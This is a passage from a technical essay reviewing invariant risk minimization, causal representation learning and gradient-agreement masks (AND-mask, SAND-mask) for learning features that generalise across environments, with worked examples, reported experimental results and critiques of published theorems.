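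The feature in the last row is more troubling because it depends heavily on the score S, yet its penalty is zero at both hospitals and its total error is 1.82, lower than that of C. Neither raising λ nor using the ideal version of IRM can rule it out, because with normal variables the average of Y given this feature is the same at both hospitals. At a hospital with a = −1 and Var(C) = 1, the feature's error would be 7.2, compared with 1 for C and 2 for always guessing 0. Invariant causal prediction would reject the feature because its error differs between the original two hospitals.

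Data from a third hospital would solve the problem. If a = 0 and Var(C) = 1 there, the penalty is 4.15 for this feature and still zero for C. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result for linear systems, which asks for at least

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of measurements and r is the number of independent features in the representation. With two measurements and one feature, that makes three environments. A single feature of 392 measurements, which is the size of the small colour images in their main experiment, would need 783. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

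### Colored MNIST

The best-known of these experiments uses MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a task with a known spurious signal, which they named Colored MNIST:

1. They gave each image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9.
2. They flipped the label of each image with probability 25%.
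3. They coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the final label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

The flipped labels are essential to the design because they make the mechanism the weaker signal in training, as C is in the running example. They limit a predictor that reads every digit correctly to 75% accuracy, whereas one that uses only colour is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

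| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a network that had no access to colour, even though colour was not labelled as the spurious signal. The only evidence in the training data that colour was spurious was the difference between 80% and 90% agreement.

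The way the researchers selected the IRM model weakens this result. They tried many random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this favoured IRM because the settings for pooled training were arbitrary. They repeated the experiment with squared error and compared both methods over the full range of settings. IRM still had a much lower test loss, so its advantage was real. But when they selected a network using only the training environments, its test loss was higher than that of a predictor that always outputs 0.

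Others have found the method hard to use. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, reached more than 60% test accuracy after its programmer tried many settings, but training was unstable across random seeds. Training failed most often when the penalty had too much weight. A constant feature of 0 has no penalty in any environment, so the network settled on a constant output with 50% accuracy.

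*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a replacement for IRM, reports what looks like the same collapse. In one version of Colored MNIST, IRM had a test loss of 0.69, compared with 1.44 for pooled training and 0.58 for an ideal reference model. A predictor that assigns both labels a probability of 50% also has a loss of 0.69, so although IRM avoided the spurious signal, it may have done so only by learning nothing. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, also found that performance could fall dramatically when the spurious signal was strongly correlated with the label.

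### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one spurious signal and two training environments, but real images may have thousands of spurious signals. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how the number of spurious signals affects IRM in a model with two kinds of hidden features. The relation of invariant features to the label is the same in every environment, while that of environmental features varies. The learner has access only to a mixture of the two.

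If the mixture is linear and there are more environments than environmental features, then apart from some special cases, any useful solution that satisfies IRM's condition uses only invariant features. If there are only as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the condition and has a lower loss than one that uses only invariant features. The theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more examples from the same environments does not help.

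The condition can fail. Suppose half the patients are ill (Y = 1) and half are well (Y = −1). Staff record two scores, each a multiple of Y plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The multiples are 1 and 2 at the first hospital, and 2 and 1 at the second. Neither score has a stable relation with the illness, but their sum is 3Y plus noise with variance 2 at both hospitals. A predictor based on the sum is right for 98% of patients. If the only invariant feature is Y plus noise with variance 1, a predictor based on it is right for 84%.

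IRM would therefore include the sum. At a new hospital where the multiples were −1 and −2, predictions from the sum alone would be correct for only 2% of patients. Adding a training hospital where both multiples are 1 would prevent this, because no weighted sum of the two scores has the same relation with Y at all three training hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compare their count of required environments with the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires more even under favourable assumptions. The theorem also doesn't establish what happens when there are too few environments. The count from Rosenfeld and colleagues applies only to their classification model. In the regression example, two hospitals were not enough even though S was the only environmental feature.

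If the mixture is non-linear, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, their formula allows a version that differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training examples in a million. Its penalty is tiny, so distinguishing it from the ideal predictor would take an enormous dataset. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the region where it uses only the invariant features, and there it makes the same predictions as a predictor trained on the pooled data. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, nearly all of its predictions are wrong.

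The researchers conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on pooled training in this setting. It fails unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and when they do, pooled training should also do well. The researchers extend the argument to several later objectives, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. Their theorem proves that a bad predictor with a very good score exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and the networks trained on Colored MNIST did better than the theorem's worst case. Because such a predictor exists, a low penalty does not prove that a network has learned the mechanism.

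### The ideal and the practical objective

Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result applies to the ideal version of IRM, which considers every possible function of the feature. Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with the practical version, which checks only whether multiplying the feature by a constant would reduce the loss.

A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Each bit is 1 or −1 and matches the label Y unless a random error flips it. The digit bit's error rate is the same in every environment, while the colour bit's varies. With the original error rates, 25% for the digit and 10% or 20% for the colour depending on the environment, the practical objective selects the same predictor as the ideal one.

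They then lowered the digit's error rate to 10% and set the colour's error rate to 20% and 25% in training and 90% in testing. The digit is now the better signal everywhere, so this should be an easier problem. The table gives each predictor's output when the digit bit is 1, and its loss, which is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output if colour bit is 1 | Output if colour bit is −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
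|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version depends on colour even more than pooled training does. When both bits are 1, it outputs 0.956, which is too high, since the true average of Y is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When the bits disagree, it outputs 0.294, which is too low, since the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. In both environments, these errors cancel exactly in the penalty, so no single multiplier would improve the predictor. The ideal version excludes this predictor because an unrestricted function could correct each output separately.

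More environments of the same kind cannot exclude this predictor, because its penalty is zero in all of them, including the test environment. With more environments, the practical objective would select the ideal predictor only if the colour's average error rate were roughly between 29% and 71%, because the digit-only predictor has the lower loss in that range. However, all the predictors in the table except the last choose the label that the digit indicates, so they all have 90% test accuracy, and the harm is in their confidence.

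When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these error rates, IRM and pooled training had about the same test loss. The two-bit calculation had predicted that IRM would do worse, but IRM only lost its advantage. The failure was more apparent in a network that processed colour and shape separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

Random variation in finite samples can also make the practical version fail. In another example with three training environments, it finds the right predictor if λ is infinite and the error rates are exact. But if the rates change by at most half a percentage point, as they might in a finite sample, the only predictor left is the one that always outputs 0. A moderate λ tolerates such differences better, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

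Even the ideal version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can select the predictor with the higher worst-case loss when two predictors are invariant. In one example, the first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 depending on the environment. If all the training environments come from the lower part of that range, IRM selects the second predictor.

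### When the invariant features are learnable

These results left it unclear whether the failures came from IRM or from the problem itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study the problem in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* In their model, the input has an invariant part and a spurious part. The target's distribution given the invariant part is the same in every environment, while the spurious part's distribution given the invariant part differs between at least two environments. For their statistical results, they also assume that all variables are normally distributed and that the invariant part has the same distribution in every environment.

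They measure how diverse the environments are with a number γ, which depends on how much the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant features, changes between environments. In the running example, patients with exposure C have an average score of a·C. If Var(C) = 1 at two hospitals and a = 1 at the first, then γ = 1 when a = 2 at the second, and γ = 2 when a = −1 there. If a is the same at both, then γ = 0, and comparing the hospitals cannot identify the invariant feature, however much data is available.

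When the spurious features respond to the label, as S does, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k is the number of invariant dimensions and m is the number of environments. With far fewer examples, every method has a large error in the worst case. With far more, some method succeeds. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total is unchanged unless the new environments are more diverse.

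This formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. In the simplest case, that takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find an invariant feature in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues start with a hypothetical prediction problem where the target depends on a combination of a few variables hidden among many. They assume that an exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They then add one spurious variable, equal to a multiple of the target plus noise, with a different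 multiple in each environment. Any polynomial-time method for finding the invariant feature would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires only two environments.

The result assumes that such a prediction problem exists, which nobody has proved. The researchers cite related problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, but do not derive their assumption from them. The difficulty also comes entirely from the original prediction problem. A simple comparison of covariances identifies the spurious variable, so the theorem does not show that spurious signals make learning harder.

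Their simulations compare exhaustive search with faster methods on problems with 20 features, of which four are invariant. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Diversity also had a large effect. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method selected correctly from 20%, the rate expected from random selection, to 100%.

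They also report results on Colored MNIST with γ = 0.4. One of the methods actively suppresses information about colour.

| Training images | Grayscale images | Colour suppressed | IRM | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

These accuracies are not comparable with the 2019 figures. The network trained on grayscale images reached 93%, which would be impossible if 25% of the test labels were random errors. Pooled training reached 90%, so the spurious signal also reduced accuracy much less than in the original design. IRM's lead over pooled training was three percentage points with 500 images, only slightly more than the variation between runs, and one point with 2,000.

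In a separate test, the researchers compared γ = 0 with γ = 0.8. IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 61% to 84%, and pooled training's rose from 54% to 76%, so more diverse environments helped both methods by a similar amount. IRM was already seven points ahead at γ = 0, where the researchers' theory implies that comparing environments cannot identify the invariant feature. Some of its advantage may therefore come from another effect of the penalty, such as discouraging overconfident predictions.

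### What stays ambiguous in learned causal variables

IRM needs only a feature that predicts well in every environment, while causal representation learning aims to recover all the hidden variables and the causal graph that connects them. Earlier work often assumed hard interventions on one hidden variable at a time. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) consider this assumption unrealistic, since an experimenter can hardly target a variable that nobody has identified.

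They allow environments to change any number of mechanisms at once, as long as the causal graph and the way the hidden variables produce the measurements stay the same. For linear systems, they prove that as many environments as there are hidden variables can be enough to recover the whole graph. The strengths of the arrows must vary sufficiently between environments. The noise terms must also have different distributions, of which at most one is normal, so the running example would need different noise.

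The hidden variables themselves remain partly ambiguous. A variable can be mixed up with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything that the variable affects. In the chain C → Y → S, the score S has no effects, so it meets this condition trivially with respect to Y. Suppose a learner recovers S′ = S + Y in place of S. Its equation is

S′ := (a + 1)·Y + V,

which has the same form as the equation for S, with a different coefficient. Since a may take any value in each environment, no comparison of environments can distinguish S from S′. By contrast, C has no causes, and Y affects S while C does not affect S directly, so the learner can recover both of them up to their scale.

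Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is essentially unavoidable in their setting. It remains even with soft interventions on one variable at a time, and they prove a similar result for non-linear systems. A hard intervention can remove the ambiguity because it cuts the variable off from its causes. If an experimenter made S independent of Y, S′ would still vary with Y.

The ambiguity may not affect prediction. In the earlier example, where poor housing H increases both exposure C and illness Y, a learner might recover C + H instead of C. Given H, C + H predicts Y exactly as well as C does. But someone who treated C + H as a measure of exposure would wrongly conclude that a family's exposure had fallen when it moved to better housing, even if its exposure had stayed the same.

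## Explanations that are hard to vary

Invariant risk minimization evaluates a feature by how well a single predictor can use it in every environment. Parascandolo and colleagues proposed testing instead whether the environments push a network's weights in the same direction during training. The idea behind this test comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all progress comes from the search for good explanations. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, Deutsch holds that a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary.

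Deutsch's example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, which Today retells in a review of the book, the goddess Demeter has to give up her daughter Persephone for part of every year, and her sadness causes winter. Another god or another reason for sadness would explain winter in Greece just as well. A storyteller could also choose whether Demeter's sadness chills the whole world or only Greece. Both versions fit the Greek seasons, but they predict different weather in Australia.

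The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. Anyone who accepts this explanation for Greece must also accept that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, because the same tilt produces both.

A simple explanation can still be easy to vary. In *David Deutsch*, an online discussion of Deutsch's 2009 talk, one commenter took "hard to vary" to mean only "lacking unnecessary details". Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details, but is a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard because it is too easy to vary. This matters for machine learning because spurious signals often give very simple rules.

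### The inconsistency score

Parascandolo and colleagues treat an explanation as a setting of a network's weights, θ, and varying it as changing those weights. They illustrate this with a two-weight model and two observations, A and B. The average loss is zero at two points, (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). From the same starting weights, training on A alone or B alone can reach the first point but not the second. The second appears as a solution only when the two losses are averaged, and the average loss doesn't distinguish the two points.

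Their inconsistency score measures this difference:

1. Train on the pooled data until the weights settle at some θ*.
2. Choose an environment e. Find all the weights that one can reach from θ* by gradual changes that keep the loss in e within a small amount ε of its value at θ*. Call this set Nₑ. With data from e alone, there is little reason to prefer θ* to anything else in Nₑ.
3. Calculate the loss of each member of Nₑ in another environment e′, and compare it with the loss of θ* in e.
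4. Repeat this for every pair of environments, and take the largest difference.

In symbols,

I(θ*) = max over e, e′ and θ in Nₑ of |Lₑ′(θ) − Lₑ(θ*)|.

This definition comes from the version Parascandolo and colleagues published in 2021. Their October 2020 version uses Lₑ(θ) instead of Lₑ(θ*), which changes the score by at most ε. The two versions of the Demeter myth are like two members of Nₑ, with Greece as e and Australia as e′.

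A learning algorithm may reach different weights from different starting points. Its *invariant learning consistency* is therefore defined as minus the average inconsistency of the weights it reaches from random starting points. An engineer can improve this consistency by changing either the algorithm or the kind of network.

The score works as intended only if θ* fits every environment almost perfectly. In the running example, suppose half the patients come from a hospital with a = 1 and half from one with a = −1. Pooled training selects C alone, which has an error of 1 at both. At the hospital with a = 1, S alone also has an error of 1, and a gradual path leads from C to S through predictors with the same error. But at the hospital with a = −1, S alone has an error of 9. The inconsistency of C is therefore at least 8, even though C is the invariant predictor. Noise in Y causes this problem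 by letting other predictors match C's error at one hospital. The researchers' analysis of the score assumes zero loss in every environment, which excludes this case.

### A patchwork of two neurons

Parascandolo and colleagues call a solution with low consistency a *patchwork*, because it sews together separate strategies for separate environments. Their example is a network with two neurons:

f(x) = θ₅·σ(θ₁x + θ₂) + θ₆·σ(θ₃x + θ₄), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

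The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. The target is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, and from 1 to 2 between x = 0.7 and x = 0.8. Environment A contains the points with x below 0.5, and environment B contains the rest.

The weights (100, −45, 100, −75, 1, 1) fit the staircase well. One neuron switches on at x = 0.45 and the other at x = 0.75, so each builds one step. (The text of both versions gives the second weight as −50, which would put the lower step in the wrong place. The published plot uses −45.)

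In environment A, the neuron for the upper step never outputs more than about 10⁻¹¹, so changing its output weight θ₆ from 1 to −0.5 has almost no effect. In environment B, the same change lowers the top of the staircase from 2 to 0.5 and raises the average squared error from nearly zero to about 1.1. A larger change to θ₆ would raise the error in B further and still have almost no effect in A, so the inconsistency is very high.

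The score depends on both the function and how the network represents it. If the two neurons had to share one output weight, the network could still produce the same staircase, but changing that weight would also spoil the lower step. The example is also unusual because environments A and B have no values of x in common. No flexible learner could learn about the upper step from A's data, so the high inconsistency here partly reflects this lack of overlap.

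### Why averaging acts like OR

Parascandolo and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary training can miss an invariant mechanism. First, training stops once the loss is low, so a network that has already fitted the data with shortcuts is unlikely to learn anything else. Second, training calculates the gradient for each example separately, and every pattern looks relevant in a dataset of one. For instance, training on a single patient with high exposure, a high score and severe illness tends to increase the weights on both C and S. Third, training averages these gradients, which reduces the pooled loss quickly but hides inconsistencies between them.

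Suppose environment A has the gradient (1, 0) and environment B has the gradient (0, 1), so each affects only one weight. The average is (0.5, 0.5), so both weights change. This resembles a logical OR because a weight changes if *either* environment's gradient would change it. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so here it is zero for both weights. It resembles a logical AND because it is large only if both numbers are.

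The same contrast applies to the shape of the loss around a minimum. If the minimum loss is zero, the loss close to it is roughly ½λ(θ − θ*)² for a single weight, where the curvature λ measures how steeply the loss rises. Suppose a network has two weights, with curvatures of 0.01 and 1 in environment A and 1 and 0.01 in environment B. For each weight, the arithmetic mean of the curvatures is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1. If every curvature were 0.505 instead, the arithmetic mean would be unchanged, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.505.

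Near the minimum θ*, the gradient for a weight θ is λ(θ − θ*), where λ is the curvature. Taking the geometric mean of the gradients therefore slows training in directions where the curvature differs between environments. The researchers accept slower training in return for greater consistency.

### Checking the bound

Parascandolo and colleagues also relate the inconsistency score to the two means. They assume two environments, zero loss at the minimum, and weights that do not interact, so that each weight has its own curvature in each environment. For each weight, divide the arithmetic mean of its two curvatures by their geometric mean, and let R be the product of these ratios. Their result is

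I(θ*) ≤ 2ε·R².

The constant 2 in the bound is wrong. A single weight θ with a curvature of 1 in environment A and 100 in environment B is a counterexample. The loss is θ²/2 in A and 50θ² in B, so when the loss in A is at most ε, the loss in B can reach 100ε. The inconsistency is therefore 100ε. The arithmetic mean of the curvatures is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10, so the ratio R is 5.05 and the bound is only 51ε.

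The steps of their derivation support a constant of 4. For a single weight with curvatures λ_A and λ_B, the inconsistency is ε times the larger curvature divided by the smaller, so

I(θ*) ≤ ε·(λ_A + λ_B)²/(λ_A·λ_B) = 4ε·R².

With several weights, the one with the largest ratio determines the inconsistency. The ratio of an arithmetic to a geometric mean is always at least 1, so the largest ratio cannot exceed the product R, and the bound still holds. At the end of the proof, the researchers mistakenly lose a factor when they take a square root. In the example, the corrected bound is 102ε. The published version still has the constant 2. For a single weight, this constant fails whenever one curvature is more than about 2.4 times the other, and 4 is the smallest constant that always works.

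Even with the correction, inconsistency is low when the two landscapes have similar shapes. But the correct bound is too loose to be of much use for a large network. If 100 weights each have a curvature of 1 in one landscape and 2 in the other, the inconsistency is 2ε, while the bound is more than 500,000ε.

### The AND-mask

The geometric mean is awkward to use in training. It has no natural definition when gradients have opposite signs, a single zero blocks a weight completely, and calculating it reliably requires logarithms. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight, which would remove most of the difference between the two means. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary average and use the signs of the gradients to decide which weights may change. They call this rule the AND-mask:

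1. Calculate the gradient of the loss separately in each of d environments.
2. For each weight, subtract the number of negative gradients from the number of positive ones, and ignore the sign of the result.
3. If the result is at least τ·d, update the weight using the average gradient. Otherwise, leave the weight alone for this step.

The threshold τ ranges from 0, where the rule reduces to ordinary training, to 1, where all environments must agree.

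To find out how well the mask removes noise, suppose the gradients for a weight are random, with each environment equally likely to give a positive or a negative sign. The probability that at least t of the d environments agree is

2·(1/2)ᵈ·[C(d, t) + C(d, t + 1) + … + C(d, d)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k environments from d. The table gives the results for ten environments.

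| Threshold τ | Environments that must agree | Chance that a random gradient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2 in 1,024 (0.2%) |
| 0.8 | 9 of 10 | 22 in 1,024 (2.1%) |
| 0.6 | 8 of 10 | 112 in 1,024 (10.9%) |
| 0.4 | 7 of 10 | 352 in 1,024 (34.4%) |

Averaging also weakens random gradients, but more slowly as the number of environments grows. For normally distributed gradients with variance 1, the expected square of the average across d environments is 1/d, or 0.1 with ten environments. A unanimous mask reduces it to about 0.0013. The researchers prove that this masked value shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, for a fixed level of required agreement above one half. The last line of their proof omits one term of a sum, which makes the bound zero when agreement must be unanimous. Restoring the term does not change the exponential rate.

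They also prove a convergence result for training with the mask. If the steps are small enough, each one reduces the pooled loss by at least half the learning rate times the squared length of the masked gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so after k steps the smallest squared length so far is at most a constant divided by k. However, the masked gradient can be zero before the network reaches a minimum, if the gradients from different environments conflict on every weight that still needs to change.

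### Spirals with shortcuts

The researchers' main experiment uses artificial data in which they know the mechanism and the shortcuts. Each example consists of 34 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Two of the numbers are the coordinates of a point on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each class. The other 32 are shortcuts. Each environment has its own random list of 32 numbers, which appears unchanged in every example of one class and with all its signs reversed in every example of the other. In the test data, the shortcuts are random for each example, so a network that relies on them performs no better than chance.

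The training data came from 32 environments, with 1,280 examples each. Because there were also 32 shortcut numbers, there is almost always a weighted sum of them that equals 1 for every example of one class and −1 for every example of the other. This rule is simple, quick to learn and perfectly accurate on new data from the same environments. The boundary between the spirals is much harder to learn.

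Parascandolo and colleagues compared the AND-mask with several alternatives. Ordinary pooled training did no better than chance on the test data, even with standard techniques for preventing overfitting. Domain-adversarial training also did no better than chance. It trains a second network to identify the environment from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to prevent this. It failed because a network can make the environments look alike while using only the shortcuts. Unlike invariant risk minimization, the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy, and its best settings included a threshold of 1.

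The researchers then varied the number of environments. Without the mask, the network first succeeded with 1,024 environments, 32 times as many as in the main experiment. With 128 environments, a straight boundary is already very unlikely to separate the classes by the shortcuts alone, but a network can also draw curved boundaries. More environments eventually make the shortcuts harder to fit than the spirals, even if the network ignores which environment each example came from.

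The comparison is less certain because the researchers stopped any run whose training accuracy exceeded 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%. They did this to save computing time, but it could have ended some pooled runs that would have learned the spirals later.

The design also suits the mask unusually well. Each shortcut number is associated with a given class in about half the environments and with the opposite class in the rest, so the sign of this association is unpredictable. Most spurious signals in real data probably change sign less often.

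### Photographs with wrong labels

Parascandolo and colleagues next used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They treated each image as its own environment, so the mask required agreement among the 80 images in each training batch. Domain-adversarial training would be impractical because the second network would need a separate output for every image.

One test replaced all the training labels with random ones. No mechanism connects these labels to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Without the mask, the network memorised the random labels, but raising the mask's threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. With the original labels, the network generalised with or without the mask, although accuracy declined at higher thresholds.

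The low thresholds in this experiment are much less strict than a logical AND, which would require all 80 images to agree. At τ = 0.05, only 42 of the 80 must agree, and about 74% of purely random gradients would survive. About 43% would survive at τ = 0.1, and about 9% at τ = 0.2.

In another test, they shuffled only 25% of the training labels. The ordinary network eventually memorised the wrong labels, and its accuracy on test images peaked early, then fell. With τ = 0.2, the masked network's test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. It also matched the wrong labels less often than chance, because it usually gave the correct class instead.

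These tests provide good evidence that the mask discourages memorisation, but weaker evidence that it discourages reliance on spurious signals. A wrong label affects one image, whereas a background such as grass may appear in most images of a class. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a network that relied on common backgrounds would still do well on them.

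### Imitating an expert player

CoinRun is a video game in which a character collects coins and avoids enemies. A program generates new levels with different backgrounds and layouts, but the rules and physics stay the same. Parascandolo and colleagues trained an expert player on the full range of levels for 400 million steps. They then trained a second network to imitate it, using 1,000 game images from each of 64 levels, and tested the imitator on 2,000 images from 2,000 new levels.

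They could not apply the mask in its usual form because standard software sums the gradients in a batch, which makes it inefficient to compare their individual signs. Instead, they drew each batch from a single level and kept a running average of the sign of each weight's gradient. A weight could change only if this average was far enough from zero, which meant that its gradient had mostly had the same sign across recent levels.

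The researchers tried 1,024 combinations of settings with the mask and 1,024 without it, and compared the ten best runs of each kind. The masked networks came closer to the expert's choices on new levels. The five best masked networks had a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert of 0.0165 to 0.0167, where zero means perfect imitation. Their thresholds were between 0.36 and 0.47, so they did not require unanimous agreement either.

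The result is encouraging because the new levels are real changes of environment, but the researchers selected the best runs by their loss on those same levels. They also measured only how well the network imitated the expert, not how many coins it would have collected.

### When a spurious signal keeps its sign

The most serious objection to the AND-mask is that a spurious signal can vary between environments without changing direction. In the running example, if a linear predictor starts with weights of zero on both C and S, at hospitals where C has variance 1, the gradients of the average squared error are −2 for C and −4a for S. A negative gradient means training should increase the weight.

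| Hospital | Gradient for C | Gradient for S |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | −2 | −4 |
| a = −1 | −2 | 4 |
| a = 2 | −2 | −8 |

If the two training hospitals have a = 1 and a = −1, a unanimous mask blocks updates to the weight on S and allows updates to the weight on C. The weight on C rises to 1, the two hospitals' gradients for S still have opposite signs, and training ends with the right predictor. This works even if 90% of the patients come from the hospital with a = 1, because the mask counts each hospital equally. Pooled training on the same patients would give S a weight of about 0.34.

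If the training hospitals instead have a = 1 and a = 2, the gradients for S initially have the same sign in both, so the mask has no effect at first. With small steps and no momentum, masked training stops at about 0.18·C + 0.41·S, while pooled training with equal shares ends at 0.4·C + 0.4·S. In a new hospital with a = −1, the masked predictor has an error of about 3.6, slightly worse than the pooled predictor's 3.1. Using C alone gives an error of 1.

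Starting from the correct predictor, C, would not help. The gradients for S would be −2 at one hospital and −4 at the other, so gradient descent on either hospital's data would increase the weight on S. Taking the geometric mean of the gradients would not remove the signal either, because the mean is zero only if one of the gradients is zero.

The strength of the relation between S and Y still differs between these hospitals. Invariant risk minimization uses this kind of evidence, but the AND-mask discards it because it considers only signs. In real data, changes in strength are probably more common than reversals. For example, cows may stand on grass more often in one country than another, but a country where grass was evidence against a cow would be surprising.

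### Cows without grass

Parascandolo and colleagues discuss the cow photographs of Arjovsky and colleagues, and argue that a learner should not need photographs from a second country to find out that grass is spurious. If the learner treats each photograph as its own environment, it can rule out grass as what makes something a cow, because 20% of the cow photographs from the first country have no grass, while all of them should contain a cow.

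This is a much stricter idea of invariance, and the researchers acknowledge its weakness. If some photographs labelled "cow" do not contain a cow, the learner might also discard the features of cows. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Colour agrees with the training labels more often than the digit does, so a rule that selects whatever agrees with the label most often would select colour.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose all the patients come from the hospital with a = 1, and each patient counts as an environment. At weights of zero, the gradient favours a larger weight on C for 75% of the patients and a larger weight on S for about 80%. With τ = 0.55, the mask requires agreement among at least 77.5% of the patients, so in a large sample it would block updates to the weight on C, the cause, and allow updates to the weight on S, the spurious signal.

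Treating each example as an environment can separate a mechanism from a shortcut only if the mechanism is more reliable than the shortcut. When the target is noisy and a spurious signal is strong, the learner needs environments that differ in how the signal behaves.

### Dead zones

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, describe several ways the AND-mask can fail even when the environments disagree about the spurious signal. The main problem is what they call *dead zones*, regions where the mask blocks updates to a weight even though the pooled loss could still fall. Across n environments, the gradient for each weight has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, and only two of them are unanimous. If all patterns were equally likely, a weight would be stuck with probability (2ⁿ − 2)/2ⁿ, which is 99.8% for ten environments.

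This is the calculation behind the 2 in 1,024 chance that a random gradient survives. The mask protects a network from noise by freezing its weights, but it also freezes them when the environments disagree for other reasons. In the running example with a = 1 and a = 2, training stops in a dead zone. The average gradient for C there is about −0.4, so the weight on C should increase, but the mask freezes it because the hospitals' gradients no longer agree.

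An optimiser with momentum can escape a dead zone because it keeps moving a weight in the direction of earlier gradients. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested this on the spirals with 20 random seeds. Performance depended strongly on the amount of momentum, and the network failed to learn the spirals without momentum. This weakens the claim that the mask alone finds the mechanism.

The mask is also sensitive to noise, because it counts the sign of a tiny gradient as much as that of a large one. If three environments have gradients of −4, −4 and 0.001, a mask that requires every sign to agree blocks the weight's update. Adding noise to the spiral coordinates reduced test accuracy. Results also varied with the initial weights, since a network can start in a dead zone or soon enter one.

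### Smoother masks and other forms of agreement

The solution that Shahtalebi and colleagues propose, the SAND-mask, multiplies each average gradient by a number between 0 and 1:

m = max(0, tanh((s − τ)/σ²)).

Here s is the absolute value of the average sign, so it equals 1 when all the environments agree on the sign, and σ² is the variance of the gradients divided by the square of their average. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its input increases from 0. The result is close to 1 when the gradients agree in both sign and size, and smaller when they agree only in sign.

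This uses some of the information that the AND-mask discards. With a = 1 and a = 2, the gradients for S at weights of zero are −4 and −8. Their average is −6 and their variance is 4, so σ² = 4/36, or about 0.11. With τ = 0.9, the mask multiplies the gradients for S by about 0.72. The gradients for C are equal, so the mask multiplies them by 1. The spurious signal still enters the predictor, but more slowly. If the predictor is already C, the gradients for S are −2 and −4, which gives the same 0.72, so training again moves away from the right answer.

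Shahtalebi and colleagues compared the methods on spirals with 16 environments. They chose each method's settings once with held-out data from the training environments and once with data from the test environment.

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on training environments | Test accuracy, settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
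| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.25% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

The SAND-mask did much worse than the AND-mask on this dataset, and its developers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why. They claim better results on Colored MNIST, but IRM scored higher there when they chose the settings using the test environment.

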